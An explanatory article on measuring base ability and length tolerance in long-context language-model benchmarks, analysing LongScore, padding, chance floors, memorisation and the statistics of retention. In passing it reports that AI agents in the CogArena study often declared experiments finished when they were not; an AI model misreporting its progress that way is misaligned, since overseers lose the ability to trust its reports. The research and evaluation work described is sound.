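# Base Ability and Task Difficulty in Long-Context Benchmarks: When Scores Can Compare Models

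## What long-context scores measure and why base ability matters

A long-context benchmark tests how well a language model does a task when it has to work from a very long text, such as a novel, a code repository, or a few years of company filings. Researchers and developers use these benchmarks to choose between models or training methods, and they often reduce the results to one number per model. These numbers are harder to compare than they look, because a model can score badly on a long input for two different reasons. It may be able to do the task on a single page but fail when the text is long, or it may be unable to do the task even on a single page, in which case the length may have little to do with the failure. A model's base ability is how well it can do the underlying task when the input is short, and much of the trouble in comparing long-context scores comes from ignoring it.

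Text length is measured in tokens, the units in which a model processes text. A token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and 100 tokens make roughly 75 English words, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. A model's context window is all the text it can refer to while it writes a response, including the response itself. Meta's Llama 2 had a window of about 4,000 tokens (4k), and Llama 3.1 had one of 128k. Anthropic's current flagship models take up to a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context*. A model with a large window may still use its contents poorly. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Context windows*, accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows.

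A benchmark consists of items, each of which is a test question with its context and correct answer. Accuracy is the percentage of items that a model gets right. An evaluator who runs the same kind of item at several lengths gets a curve of accuracy against length. The score at the shortest length is the base score, which estimates base ability, and the score at each greater length is a long score.

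### Making a short task long

Evaluators usually get such a curve by padding, which means surrounding the short passage that contains a question's answer with irrelevant text. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) uses a simple version of this method. It keeps the answer-bearing passage the same at every length and places 128-token chunks from other items in the same dataset in front of it until the context reaches the target length. It discards any chunk that contains the answer. Because the evidence never changes, a fall in accuracy as the padding grows is an effect of the padding.

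Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, also checked whether the model could still find the evidence. They put the evidence at the start of the input, the question at the end, and essays by Paul Graham in between. At 30k tokens, Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, could recite the evidence and question word for word for 970 of 1,000 items from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Its accuracy on those items still fell by 24.2%. They deliberately chose tasks on which most models do well when the input is short, which allows them to attribute the later failures to length.

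Benchmarks that use real long documents lack this control. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) notes that context length and task difficulty do not vary independently in LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions over naturally occurring texts. Its 200k-token items may simply be harder questions than its 20k-token ones. Results from *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026), which collected 6,550 questions over natural contexts of 32k to 256k tokens, suggest that this is a serious problem. Among those questions, doubling the number of reasoning steps that depend on one another was associated with about as large a drop in score as doubling the length.

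Padding a task with unrelated essays is unrealistic, because people rarely ask about one paragraph buried in such text. Padding it with documents similar to the relevant one is more realistic, but the model may confuse them with the evidence, which would make the task harder for reasons other than length.

### What an average over lengths mixes together

Many benchmarks average a model's scores across input lengths. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluations often conflate three things: how much context a model accepts, which operations it can perform on that context, and how those operations degrade as the input grows. A plain average over lengths conflates the last two.

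The clearest illustration is in *100-LongBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which compares Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen 2.5 7B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, on a task called Counting Stars. The evaluator adds a sentence to each of four passages in which a little penguin counts some number of stars. The model must then choose the option that lists the four numbers in the right order. The wrong options have swapped or altered numbers. The paper reports each long score as a percentage change from the base score, and the following accuracies are calculated from those changes.

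| Counting Stars, % correct | Base | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k | 256k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6 | 50 | 56 | 53 | 55 | 38 | 29 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.9 | 71 | 71 | 72 | 56 | 33 | 1 |

Qwen averages 60.6 from 8k to 128k and Llama averages 50.4, so Qwen ranks as the better long-context model by average score. Its lead comes from the shorter contexts, where it starts far higher. Qwen's score then falls much faster than Llama's, so the two are level by 64k and Llama is ahead beyond that.

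Qwen has a higher average long score than Llama because its base score is 45% higher, even though it keeps a smaller share of that score as the input grows. Retention at a given length is the long score divided by the base score, so the average long score equals the base score times the average retention. For Llama that is 60.6 × 0.832 = 50.4, and for Qwen it is 87.9 × 0.689 = 60.6. Someone who saw only the two averages could not tell this case from one in which Qwen tolerated length better.

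The scores at the extreme lengths are slightly weaker evidence than Yang and colleagues suggest when they describe Llama as excelling there. At 128k the gap is five items in a hundred, which could easily be luck. At 256k the gap is enormous, but that length is outside both models' context windows. Llama 3.1 has a claimed window of 128k, and Qwen has a claimed window of 32k, which the researchers extended to 128k with a method called YaRN. Qwen's score of 1 at 256k is also well below what guessing would normally produce on a multiple-choice task, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers altogether. The middle of the table gives better evidence that the two models respond differently to length, since Qwen drops from 72 to 56 between 32k and 64k while Llama does not drop.

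The average is still useful. Qwen is the better choice for someone who wants correct answers from 32k-token documents, regardless of how its scores change at longer lengths. But the average is a poor measure of how well a model tolerates length, which is how people tend to read it.

Models with high base ability can still do badly on long inputs, so base ability and tolerance for length need separate measurements. Du and colleagues tested three commercial models on MMLU, using only blank space as padding. Without padding, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini had almost the same accuracy, between 81.9 and 82.4. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, the reported drops were 1.0 for GPT-4o, 3.9 for Gemini and 67.6 for Claude. (The Claude figure may be unreliable, because the same table has identical rows for Claude on two other tasks, which looks like a copying error.) *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026)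 also found a loose link between short and long scores, in a set of models that differ in small details of their design. Scores at 8k tokens, taken before the training stage that extends the context window, accounted for only about a third of the variation in long-context scores after it (R² = 0.32). Some of the remaining variation must come from the training in between, so this is weaker evidence about a finished model's short and long scores than it first appears, but it does count against using a short test as a substitute for a long one.

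### 100-LongBench and LongScore

Yang and colleagues built 100-LongBench to pull the two quantities apart. It has eight tasks, in four pairs:

- **Key retrieval.** KV Retrieval hides three linked pairs of random codes in the text and asks for the code that goes with a given one. Counting Stars is the other task.
- **Information retrieval.** In Passage Retrieval the model gets a summary and must say which article it belongs to. In Passage Count some articles appear more than once, and the model must say how many different ones there are.
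- **Comprehension.** The model answers questions about one document or about several.
- **Summarisation.** The model summarises one document or several.

The researchers score the first four tasks by accuracy. For the other four, a second language model grades the output, multiplying a mark for fluency by a mark for correctness or relevance. In the question-answering tasks, the researchers also drop any question the model can answer well without the documents, because such a question measures memory.

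For most tasks, the long input consists of the relevant material plus as many distractor articles as fit under the target length, all in shuffled order. The distractors come from similar sources, so that the input resembles the search results a model might face in practice. Passage Count is an exception because it has no separate padding. A longer input probably means more articles to tell apart, so the task itself grows with the length.

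Each task has 100 samples at each of 8k, 16k, 32k, 64k and 128k tokens, with some models going on to 256k. For the base score the researchers average the results at 2k, 4k and 6k, with a third of the samples at each. (They call this number "Base Ability", though strictly it is a measurement of base ability, with all the error that a measurement has.) They then define their new measure:

LongScore = (long score − base score) / base score

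LongScore is retention minus one. A score of zero means the model does as well on long input as on short input, and −50% means it has lost half its base score.

The main comparison covers four models. Llama 3.1 8B has a base score of 44.0 across the eight tasks and an average of 36.3 over the five longer lengths. The difference is −7.7, or −17.5% of the base score. Yang and colleagues report −17.4% because of rounding. The ranks are in brackets.

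| Model | Base score | Average long score | Average LongScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 59.1 (1) | 40.7 (1) | −31.1 (4) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.4 (2) | 39.8 (2) | −30.6 (3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0 (3) | 36.3 (3) | −17.4 (1) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.7 (4) | 20.4 (4) | −28.8 (2) |

Ranking the models by average long score gives the same order as ranking them by base score, as we would expect if the average mostly reflected base ability. The LongScore ranking is completely different. Llama 3.1 8B moves from third to first, and the two Qwen models drop to the bottom.

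Llama 3.2 1B comes second, although its average long score is half that of Qwen 2.5 14B. This ranking is hard to interpret, since only 2.3 points of LongScore separate second place from fourth. In their appendix, Yang and colleagues also report a base score of 24.4 and a LongScore of −22.3 for the same model on what they label the original benchmark. They do not explain why the two sets of results differ. The model would be second with either LongScore, but the two scores differ by 6.5 points, nearly three times the gap between second and fourth place.

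LongScore is more reliable when all the base scores are high. Yang and colleagues also applied it to published results from RULER, a synthetic long-context benchmark, using the score at 4k tokens as the base. The four models had base scores between 82.3 and 96.5. Yi 34B moved ahead of Llama 3.1 70B (−7.5 against −8.6), and LWM 7B moved ahead of Phi-3 medium (−13.9 against −15.1). Both reversals are believable because the plain scores at 128k also put Yi ahead of Llama (77.3 against 66.6) and LWM ahead of Phi-3 (65.0 against 46.1).

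Yang and colleagues make another, less convincing argument for LongScore. They compare two methods of stretching a model's window, position interpolation and NTK, and point out that the gap between them is 9.3 points on LongScore and 2.0 on the plain average. But both base scores are about 19, and dividing by 0.19 makes any difference about five times larger, including a difference due to chance. The larger gap therefore doesn't show that LongScore is better at distinguishing between the methods.

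The four models in the table date from 2024 and serve only as illustration. According to the launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scores 100% on OpenAI's own eight-needle retrieval test with inputs of 256k to 512k tokens, and 96.3% from 512k to a million. Recent models still differ a good deal in how much their scores drop on longer inputs, though. Huang and colleagues tested 26 of them and measured how much of its overall score each one lost when the maximum input length was a million tokens instead of 128k. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5% and GLM-4.7, without its reasoning mode, lost 60.5%. Seven of the 26 moved by two or more places in the ranking.

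### When the base score is too low

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, LongScore, needs models with "relatively strong base ability on the task". Without it, they write, the later results may fluctuate a great deal and be less useful for comparing models. They do not specify how strong the base ability must be, and they report no experiment on the point. They keep Llama 3.2 1B in their ranking with a base score of 28.7.

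Weak base ability makes long-context scores unreliable in three ways. First, random error becomes large relative to the score. On Passage Count, Llama 3.2 1B got about 4 of 99 short items right, so one extra correct answer at a longer length raises its LongScore by about 25 points. Second, near the floor, the lowest score a test can register, a model's score can barely fall, so a model that guesses at every length will seem unaffected by length. Third, if a model already fails most items at 2k tokens, its failures at 128k are not evidence that length caused them.

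## Measuring a model's base score

A badly measured base score can make a capable model look weak or a weak model look capable. The error also spreads, because retention divides every long score by the base score. If the base score is 10% too high, retention comes out about 9% too low at every length. A sensible order of work is:

1. Choose the short lengths.
2. Find the chance level, which is the score a model can get by guessing or by answering without the document.
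3. Remove items that models can answer without the document.
4. Check that the prompt and the answer format are not holding the score down.
5. Run enough items.

Running the items comes last because the scorer should be shown to accept correct answers before anyone pays to generate thousands of them.

### Choosing the short lengths

The simplest base score is a model's score at a single length. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, start at 4k tokens, so the 4k score serves as the base. They picked 13 tasks that most models do decently on at that length. In one task, the model must list the three most frequent words in a text. They asked for only three because most models did poorly with more, even on short inputs. They warn against reading a good 4k score as perfect ability at 4k, since other researchers have seen scores fall on inputs of just a few thousand tokens.

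Yang and colleagues chose their three lengths of 2k, 4k and 6k because developers usually train a model on texts of 4k or 8k tokens first and extend its window later, so these lengths should fall within the model's original window. For models that started at 4k, however, 6k is already outside that window. Averaging over three lengths reduces the effect of an unusual score at any one of them. But if the score is already falling between 2k and 6k, the decline lowers the base score, and retention at longer lengths looks better than it should.

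Yang and colleagues also mention that a 2k-token context can hold two or more articles only if each is shorter than about 1k tokens. If the article with the answer is shorter in the base items than in the long ones, the two scores come from slightly different tasks.

Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NoLiMa*, measure the base score at much shorter lengths of 250, 500 and 1k tokens. The model must find a sentence that shares almost no words with the question. At each length, they test each of 58 questions with five background texts and 26 positions for the sentence, for a total of 7,540 tests. They average each question's scores at each length and take the highest of the three averages. The base score is the mean of these 58 maxima.

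The choice of lengths matters a good deal here because scores on this task fall early. GPT-4o mini has a base score of 84.8 but scores 67.7 at 1k and 44.2 at 4k, so an evaluator who started at 4k would be using a score that had already fallen by nearly half. The choice can also change the ranking. The last two columns of the table below give the 32k score divided by each possible base.

| NoLiMa, % correct | Base (250 to 1k) | 4k | 32k | 32k as % of base | 32k as % of 4k |
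|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 81.5 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 52.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5 | 77.6 | 29.8 | 34.1 | 38.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 84.7 | 51.0 | 28.6 | 33.8 | 56.1 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash keeps the smallest share of its score if the base comes from the shortest inputs and the largest share if it comes from 4k. Most of its decline happens before 4k, so a 4k base leaves that part out. The last column shows how much each model loses between 4k and 32k, but the 4k score is a poor estimate of base ability on this task. It seems best to measure the base score on the shortest inputs the task allows and to test at least two short lengths. If the scores at those lengths differ much, the score at the longer length already partly reflects the effect of context length.

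### Why the best of three scores is too high

Taking the maximum of a model's scores at the three short lengths tends to overestimate its base score. Suppose the true score is the same at all three lengths, and each measured score differs from it by an independent, roughly normal error. The mean of the three scores is right on average, but the largest is too high by an average of 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the error in a single score.

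Modarressi and colleagues take the maximum separately for each question, so the relevant standard error is that of a single question's score at a single length, which is based on 130 tests. If the model's true accuracy on the question is 80% and the tests are independent, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 130), or 3.5 percentage points, and the maximum is about 3 points too high. Averaging over 58 questions does not remove this bias, because it is upward for every question. A model unaffected by length would get a base score of 83 and a long score of 80, and would seem to have lost almost 4% of its ability.

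The inflation varies by model, from about 3.7 points on a question with a true accuracy of 50% to almost zero on one the model nearly always gets right. Models with middling base scores therefore tend to get the largest boost, which makes their later decline look a little steeper. The exact size is hard to know. Tests that share a background text probably succeed or fail together to some extent, which would make the standard error larger than 3.5 points. If errors are positively correlated across the three lengths, the inflation is smaller, falling from 0.85 to 0.60 standard errors at a correlation of 0.5. It is also smaller when the model really is better at one of the lengths. Llama 3.1 8B has a base score of 76.7 and a 1k score of 65.7, but the main results table omits the scores at 250 and 500 tokens, so we can't tell how much of that gap is a real decline.

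There is a reasonable case for the maximum. A model that can answer a question at any short length arguably has the ability, and a mean would penalise it for an odd failure at another length. But each long score is a single measurement, not the best of three. An evaluator can remove this bias by choosing the best length with half of the background texts and taking the score from the other half, though using the mean is simpler. The bias does not undermine the main finding of Modarressi and colleagues that 11 of 13 models score half their base or less at 32k, but a few points of inflation could matter for models close together in a ranking.

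### Finding the chance level

For a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing gives 25%. With other kinds of scoring, this floor is harder to calculate, and it is safer to measure it by running a program that guesses. Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *CogArena* for a benchmark in which AI agents take part in ten behavioural experiments through a web browser. They wrote an agent that uses no language model and presses a random valid key on every trial, ran it ten times on each experiment, and scored it with the same code as the real models.

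The random agent scored 0.159 out of 1 for accuracy and 0.184 for reproducing human behavioural patterns. The second score is well above zero partly because an effect in the right direction earns half credit even when it is not statistically significant, and random data often produces such effects. The four models averaged 0.345 for accuracy in sessions with enough data to judge, so the random agent's accuracy score was almost half of theirs. The random agent also completed every experiment, which none of the models did.

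A language model without the document can do better than random guessing, because it may remember the answer or know which answers are likely. Researchers can measure this by asking the questions with an empty context. Pardawala, Sukhani and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA-Bench*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 500 questions from BABILong, a benchmark that scatters a few simple facts through the text of books. With the full text, between 218k and 254k tokens, the model got 31.1% right (95% confidence interval 27.3 to 35.1). With no text, it got 15.0% right (12.0 to 18.0). The text therefore helped, but the model could get nearly half of its score without it, probably because many of the answers come from short lists, such as the rooms of a house.

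When Pardawala and colleagues used a compression tool to shrink the text to 32k tokens, the model scored 12.1%, about the same as it scored on these questions with no text. Without the empty-context result, we could mistake this score for a weak ability to use the compressed text.

They ran the same control on three other datasets. On LongMemEval, which has questions about long chat histories, the model scored 10.3% with an empty context and 63.2% with the full one. But 30 of the 500 questions have no answer in the history, and the correct response is to say so. A model that sees no history will naturally do that, which could account for up to 6 of the 10.3 points. On LOONG, a set of questions about financial documents, the empty-context score was 0% when only a perfect mark counted as correct, but the average mark from the same grader was 6.6 out of 100. The empty-context score therefore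 depends on the scoring rule as well as on the questions. On their version of NoLiMa, the model scored 0% with an empty context and 0.6% with the full text of about 129k tokens.

Lenient scoring can also create a floor. Hsieh and colleagues check only whether the target appears in the output, and Modarressi and colleagues accept any answer that contains the right name. These rules sensibly allow for differences in wording, but a model that named every character in the text would get full marks.

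This problem is worse for scores based on word overlap. The common F1 score combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference answer with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. *LV-Eval* (Yuan, Ning and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the reference answer "Attention is all you need". The answer "CNN is all you need" gets the one important word wrong but has an F1 of 0.80, while "Attention matters" gets 0.29.

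Yuan and colleagues tested how much the scoring method matters with ChatGLM3-6B, a model with a 32k window, on texts of 256k. They cut out the middle of each text to make it fit, so the model saw only about an eighth of it. If answers are spread evenly through the texts and the model can't guess them, it should score about 12.5 at most. This figure is rough because the texts are Chinese and their length is counted in characters, while the window is in tokens. The ordinary F1 score was 26.4. It fell to 15.5 when they gave credit only to answers with enough of the important words, and to 8.4 when they also ignored common words such as "the" and "of".

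At 16k, where the model could read the whole text, the same changes lowered the score from 66.5 to 51.2. The model keeps 40% of its 16k score at 256k under ordinary F1, but only 16% under the stricter rule. Undeserved points make up most of the 256k score but a small part of the 16k score, so lenient scoring makes the decline look smaller than it is.

*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with summaries. On one of its two summarisation tasks at 128k, ROUGE, another word-overlap measure, gave GPT-4o 17.0 and a small Mistral model 11.9. When a language model checked the summaries for fluency and the right facts, GPT-4o scored 32.9 and the Mistral model 0.2. A quick way to find this kind of floor is to score each answer against the reference for a different question, because whatever score is left has nothing to do with reading the document.

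### Removing items that need no document

An evaluator can also use the empty-context answers to drop items, as Yang and colleagues do in their question-answering tasks. This is worth doing, but it can go wrong in two ways.

It is a mistake to filter out memorized items separately for each model. Models have memorized different things, so each would end up with a different test, and their base scores would no longer be comparable. It is better to drop an item for every model if any of them can answer it blind. It is also a mistake to treat a lucky guess as memory. With four options, a single blind run would throw out about a quarter of the good items through guessing alone. If the evaluator asks each question three times with the options reshuffled and drops only items the model gets right every time, guessing removes 1 in 64.

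Yuan and colleagues change the facts instead of dropping the questions. Their annotators replace key names and phrases throughout the text, the question and the answer, so that a memorised answer becomes wrong. On a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia, this lowered the no-context score of Yi-6B from 16.1 to 6.1, that of ChatGLM3-6B from 12.2 to 5.0, and that of Llama 2 7B from 3.5 to 2.4. The drops ranged from 1.1 to 10.0 points, which is a good reason to measure the no-context score for each model.

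With the altered facts and the full text, Yi-6B scored 23.6 at 16k and 7.7 at 128k. If Yuan and colleagues had left the facts unaltered, Yi-6B could have scored about twice as high at 128k by ignoring the text and answering from memory. Models do sometimes fall back on memory. As Hsieh and colleagues added distracting paragraphs, another Yi model's question-answering scores approached its no-context score, and some of its wrong answers matched the ones it gave with no context. Models can also score below their no-context score. At 256k, Yi-6B scored 2.0 with the text and 6.1 without it.

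When facts in a text are replaced, some models detect the conflict with what they learned in training and still give the real answer. Yuan and colleagues count this as a failure to follow instructions, since the models are prompted to rely on the text alone. That seems fair, but it means a base score on altered texts can be low for a reason other than weak reading.

### Checking the prompt and the answer format

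A low base score shows low ability only if the prompt made the required output clear and the scorer marks correct answers as correct. The quickest check is to read a few dozen answers to short items that were marked wrong and sort them into incorrect answers, correct answers in an unexpected form, refusals, and answers that stop halfway.

Format problems are worst for models that have not had instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. Developers call these base models, a term unrelated to base scores. Base models have only learned to continue text, so they may respond to a bare question with a rambling continuation instead of a short answer. Many developers work on long context with base models, but most benchmarks assume instruction tuning, so these developers have had to use synthetic tasks or measure how well the model predicts text.

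Yen and colleagues deal with this by putting two worked examples in the prompt for most of their tasks. If a task involves a long document, they replace the document in each example with a short placeholder to save tokens. They report that the examples significantly help models with and without instruction tuning, so a tuned model can also score low because its prompt lacks examples. Even with the examples, they claim only that a subset of their tasks suits models without instruction tuning, and a low score from such a model on the other tasks may be weak evidence about its reading ability.

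Running the short items with and without two examples shows whether the lack of examples affects a model's base score. If the score jumps when the examples are added, the original score did not measure ability alone. Examples with placeholders are particularly useful because they can show the model what an answer looks like but not how to find one in a document, so a jump is more likely to be about format.

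Models may also copy examples from the prompt at longer lengths. Hsieh and colleagues put one example at the start of a task in which the model lists the most common words. At 128k tokens, Yi-34B copied over 80% of its outputs from that example, but it copied none on short inputs. When they removed the example, the model copied the beginning of the input instead. An evaluator who adds examples should count copied answers at every length, since a good base score will not reveal the problem.

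To prevent refusals and long explanations, Hsieh and colleagues write the opening words of the answer into the prompt and let the model continue from there. They also use each model's own chat template, the markers that its developer uses to separate a user's message from the model's reply. An evaluator can count the refusals on short items, then rerun those items with the opening words of the answer added. If the model now answers correctly, it already had the ability. Hsieh and colleagues say they did only preliminary tests of how much the wording of their prompts mattered.

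A fixed opening may also stop a model from reasoning before it answers, which can matter on long inputs even when it makes little difference on short ones. Modarressi and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on the ten hardest NoLiMa questions. Its base score was 98.3 when it answered directly and 97.1 when it was told to reason step by step. At 4k tokens, it scored 55.5 answering directly and 73.0 reasoning step by step. The base score and the long scores should use the same prompt, or the difference between them will partly reflect the prompt.

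A limit on output length can also cut answers off. Pardawala and colleagues set a limit of 1,024 tokens. The model never reached it on BABILong, but on LongMemEval it did so 156 times with the full context and 3 times with an empty one. If some of those answers were cut off before the model gave the requested information, the score would drop on long inputs for reasons unrelated to how well the model understood them. Rerunning the affected items with a higher limit would show whether this happened.

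Some answers may still be unusable after these checks, and the evaluator has to decide how to count them. Fernandez and colleagues found that 233 of their 400 sessions failed at least one completion check, most often because the agent declared the experiment finished when it was not. They report one average over all sessions and another over sessions with enough data to judge. Qwen3-VL ranked last of the four models on the first average, with 26.4, but third on the second, with 48.3.

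Base scores could be reported the same way, with one figure for all items and another for items with a usable answer. The first reflects what a user would experience, and the second is closer to ability. The second can overstate ability, though, if the model tends to break down on harder items, because those items are then excluded. If the two figures are close and a low score barely changes with examples, a different opening or a higher output limit, the model probably can't do the task. This does happen even on very short inputs. Modarressi and colleagues point out that accuracy on BABILong's counting task is only 28% with no padding.

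### Running enough items

The number of items behind a base score varies a lot. Hsieh and colleagues use 500 per task, while Yang and colleagues use about 100. NoLiMa has 7,540 tests, but they repeat the same 58 questions, and we learn less about a model's general ability from repeating a question than from asking a new one.

The base score should be based on at least as many items as any long score, because it affects every later comparison. Adding items also takes far fewer tokens for the base score than for long scores. 500 items at 2k tokens total a million tokens, about as many as eight items at 128k.

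## Calculating how much a score can move by chance

A benchmark's items are a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For an accuracy p measured on n independent items, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A model that gets 50 of 100 items right has a standard error of 5 percentage points. About 95% of measured scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true score, so this model's true accuracy could plausibly be between 40% and 60%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many items.

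The formula assumes that each answer is either right or wrong. When a grader gives partial marks, the formula tends to overstate the error, as Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. An evaluator can instead use the standard deviation of the marks divided by √n. Neither version covers other sources of variation, such as score fluctuations between checkpoints of a training run.

### Why low scores are hard to compare

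The standard error of a score is largest at 50%, and with 100 items it is 3 points at both 10% and 90%, so weak models' scores are not noisier in raw points. They are harder to tell apart because the gaps between them are so small.

Suppose two models have the same base score, and one keeps 80% of it on long inputs while the other keeps 60%. If the base score is 90%, their long scores are 72% and 54%, a gap of 18 points. If it is 10%, their long scores are 8% and 6%, a gap of 2 points. The standard error of a gap between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. With 100 items per model, the standard error falls only from 6.7 points at the higher base score to 3.6 at the lower one. The gap is therefore 2.7 standard errors when the base score is 90% and about half of one when it is 10%, even though the difference in retention is the same.

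### The standard error of retention

Dividing by the base score magnifies both the gap and the noise, so it does not fix this. It also adds the error in the base score.

Let S be the long score, measured on n items, and B the base score, measured on m other items. Suppose the measured long score is too high by a fraction a of its true value, and the measured base score by a fraction b. Measured retention is then (1 + a)/(1 + b) times its true value, which is roughly 1 + a − b if both errors are small. When the errors are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard errors) add up. The variance of a is S(1 − S)/n divided by S², or (1 − S)/(nS), and the variance of b is (1 − B)/(mB). So

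standard error of retention ≈ (S/B) × √((1 − S)/(nS) + (1 − B)/(mB))

LongScore is retention minus one, so it has the same standard error. The approximation for the standard error uses the delta method, which *Methods for confidence interval estimation of a ratio parameter* describes for ratios. The table below applies it to a model with a true retention of 80%, tested on 100 items at each length.

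| Base score (%) | Long score (%) | Standard error of long score (points) | Standard error of retention (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 72 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 50 | 40 | 4.9 | 13 |
| 20 | 16 | 3.7 | 24 |
| 10 | 8 | 2.7 | 36 |

At a base score of 20%, the 95% interval for retention runs from 32% to 128%. The true uncertainty is lopsided because retention can't go below zero but has no fixed upper limit. A common remedy is to calculate the interval on the logarithm of the ratio and convert back, as *Applying the compound Poisson process model* does for ratios of death rates. For retention, this gives an interval of 44% to 145%. With either method, the evaluator can't tell whether the longer input made the model worse or better.

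Raising the number of short base items from 100 to 1,000 would cut the standard error in that row from 24 points to 19 and would use about as many tokens as 14 items at 128k. Even a perfectly known base score would leave an error of 18 points, because the remaining noise comes from the long items.

Averaging retention over five lengths reduces the noise from the long scores but not the noise from the base score, because all five retention values use the same base score.

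### How many items a comparison needs

An evaluator can turn these formulas around to find out how many items to run. The usual standard is a test that finds a difference between identical models only 5% of the time, and detects a real difference of the stated size 80% of the time. For independent samples, this requires

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (S₁(1 − S₁) + S₂(1 − S₂)) / (S₁ − S₂)²

items per model, where S₁ and S₂ are the true long scores. The third column below applies this to models that keep 80% and 60% of the same base score. It assumes that the evaluator already knows the base scores are equal. The last column drops that assumption and compares measured retentions, with the same number of items at the short length as at the long one.

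| Base score (%) | Long scores (%) | Long items per model, bases known to be equal | Long items per model, bases measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 72 and 54 | 109 | 131 |
| 50 | 40 and 30 | 353 | 549 |
| 20 | 16 and 12 | 1,180 | 1,960 |
| 10 | 8 and 6 | 2,550 | 4,320 |

100-LongBench has 100 items per task and length, which is nearly enough to distinguish 80% from 60% retention when the base score is 90%, but far too few when it is 20%. At a base score of 10%, the comparison would take 2,550 items, or about 326 million tokens per model at a length of 128k. The difference between 80% and 60% retention is also large, and detecting one half that size would take roughly four times as many items.

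### Does a larger gap in LongScore mean better discrimination?

Yang and colleagues compared the two window-stretching methods, position interpolation (PI) and NTK, using the scores below. The paper gives two possible values for each of the last three lengths.

| | PI | NTK | PI minus NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base score | 19.18 | 19.39 | −0.21 |
| 8k | 16.47 | 15.72 | 0.75 |
| 16k | 17.67 | 16.53 | 1.14 |
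| 24k/32k | 17.10 | 16.70 | 0.40 |
| 48k/64k | 17.67 | 17.17 | 0.50 |
| 128k/256k | 0.44 | 12.88 | −12.44 |
| Average long score | 13.87 | 15.83 | −1.96 |
| LongScore (%) | −27.7 | −18.4 | −9.3 |

NTK has the higher average, but PI scores higher at four of the five lengths. NTK's entire advantage comes from the longest length, where PI's score drops sharply. Without that length, PI leads with a LongScore of −10.2%, compared with −14.7% for NTK.

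Yang and colleagues do not report error bars or the number of items for this comparison. If they used 100 items for each of the eight tasks, as in their main experiment, each score is based on 800 items. PI's average lead over the four shorter lengths is 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 0.9, so it could easily be due to chance. The 12.4-point difference at the longest length is about ten standard errors, and would still be more than three if there were only 100 items in total. The two methods therefore seem about equally good until PI breaks down at the longest length. Neither average shows this, and the size of NTK's overall win depends mostly on how many of the tested lengths are past the point where PI fails.

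The wider gap in LongScore would indicate better discrimination only if it were also larger relative to the noise. If we again assume 800 items and treat the samples as independent, the standard error of the gap is about 0.8 points for the average score and 8.9 points for LongScore. The gap is therefore about 2.5 standard errors on the average score but only about one on LongScore. Dividing by the base score made the gap nearly five times larger, but it also made the standard error eleven times larger.

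The assumed number of items doesn't affect this comparison much, since it changes both standard errors by the same factor. If PI and NTK were tested on the same short items, some of the noise in their base scores would cancel out, and LongScore would do better than this calculation suggests. But their base scores are almost identical, so LongScore would at best distinguish them about as well as the plain average does.

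The same table compares two Gemini 1.5 models, Flash and Pro. Their average scores differ by 1.8 points, almost the same as the gap between PI and NTK, but their LongScores differ by only 3.1. The Gemini models have base scores near 60, so dividing by them magnifies the gap much less. A wider gap is not a reason to prefer LongScore, but LongScore is useful when base scores differ because it then measures something the plain average doesn't.

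### One model with two base scores

Yang and colleagues list Llama 3.2 1B twice, with base scores of 28.7 and 24.4 and LongScores of −28.8 and −22.3. Chance could account for much of the difference between the two entries. If they come from independent samples of 800 items per length, the 4.3-point difference in base score is about two standard errors, and the 6.5-point difference in LongScore is less than one standard error, which is about 7 points.

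The entry with the better LongScore performs worse at every stage. Its base score is 15% lower than the other entry's, and its average long score is 7% lower. Its LongScore is better because the gap in base scores is larger. An unlucky draw of short items also lowers the base score, which makes a model look more tolerant of length.

When Yang and colleagues added healthcare and law tasks, the base score hardly changed, going from 24.4 to 24.6, but LongScore dropped from −22.3 to −30.3. They suggest that the model lacks specialised knowledge, though that would normally lower the base score too. If the samples are independent, the 8-point drop is only slightly more than one standard error, so it may be due to chance.

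### Averaging over several tasks

An evaluator can average retention across tasks in two ways, and the results may be very different. Suppose a model falls from 90% to 81% on one task and rises from 2% to 4% on another. If each task has 100 items, the rise is two extra correct answers. The relative changes are −10% and +100%, and their average is +45%, which suggests that the model gets much better on long inputs. If the evaluator averages the scores first, the average falls from 46% to 42.5%, a relative change of −7.6%.

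Average measured retention is also biased upwards, because underestimating the base score raises retention by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. With a true base score of 10% and 100 items, a true retention of 80% would be measured as about 88% or 89% on average. Averaging over more tasks of this kind won't remove the bias, and retention can't be calculated for a task with a measured base score of zero.

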